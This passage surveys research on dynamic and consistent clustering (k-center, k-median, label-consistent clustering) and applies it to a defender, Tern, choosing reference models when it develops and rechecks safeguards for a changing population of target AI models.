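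Real populations also lose members, which is harder to handle. *Fully Dynamic Consistent k-Center Clustering* (2023) explains that for most versions of this problem, the best known method was to choose all k centres again after every arrival or departure. In *Fully Dynamic k-Median with Near-Optimal Update Time and Recourse*, Bhattacharya, Costa and Farokhnejad (2024) give a method that makes far fewer changes for the version that minimises total distance, as k-medoids does. Their method keeps the total within a constant factor of the minimum, and it can give some points more weight, as a defender might for heavily used models. To simplify part of the method, they let a centre stay in place after its point has disappeared, just as a defender can keep using an example refusal from a retired model.

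Some populations force the references to change constantly. In *Competitively Consistent Clustering*, Buchbinder, Levin and Yang (2025) give the example of k + 1 distant points that take turns leaving and returning, so any good set of k centres has to change every time. They consider such cases unrealistic and compare the number of changes their method makes with the fewest anyone could have made knowing the future. Their method stays within logarithmic factors of that minimum, though it may use somewhat more than k centres. In their experiments, centres changed far less often than points arrived or left.

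Limiting the number of new centres does not limit how many targets change safeguard. *Clustering with Label Consistency* (Chakraborty, Fichtenberger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 10 points at −2, 1,000 at 0, 10 at 2 and one at 100, with centres at 0 and 100. When 1,000 new points appear at 3, moving the second centre there makes sense. The ten points at 2 are now closer to the new centre, but only by one unit each. *Label-consistent clustering for evolving data* (Gadekar, Gionis and Marette, 2025) sets a limit on reassignments, so a point may stay with its old centre even if another is closer.

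Which kind of change to limit depends on how much work each one takes. Developing a safeguard on a new reference takes as many queries as checking about 40 reassigned targets, so Tern should mainly avoid unnecessary new references. A company with hundreds of targets, or with clients who must approve every change, may care more about limiting reassignments. In either case, a target whose safeguard has just passed a recheck can keep it when a nearer reference appears.
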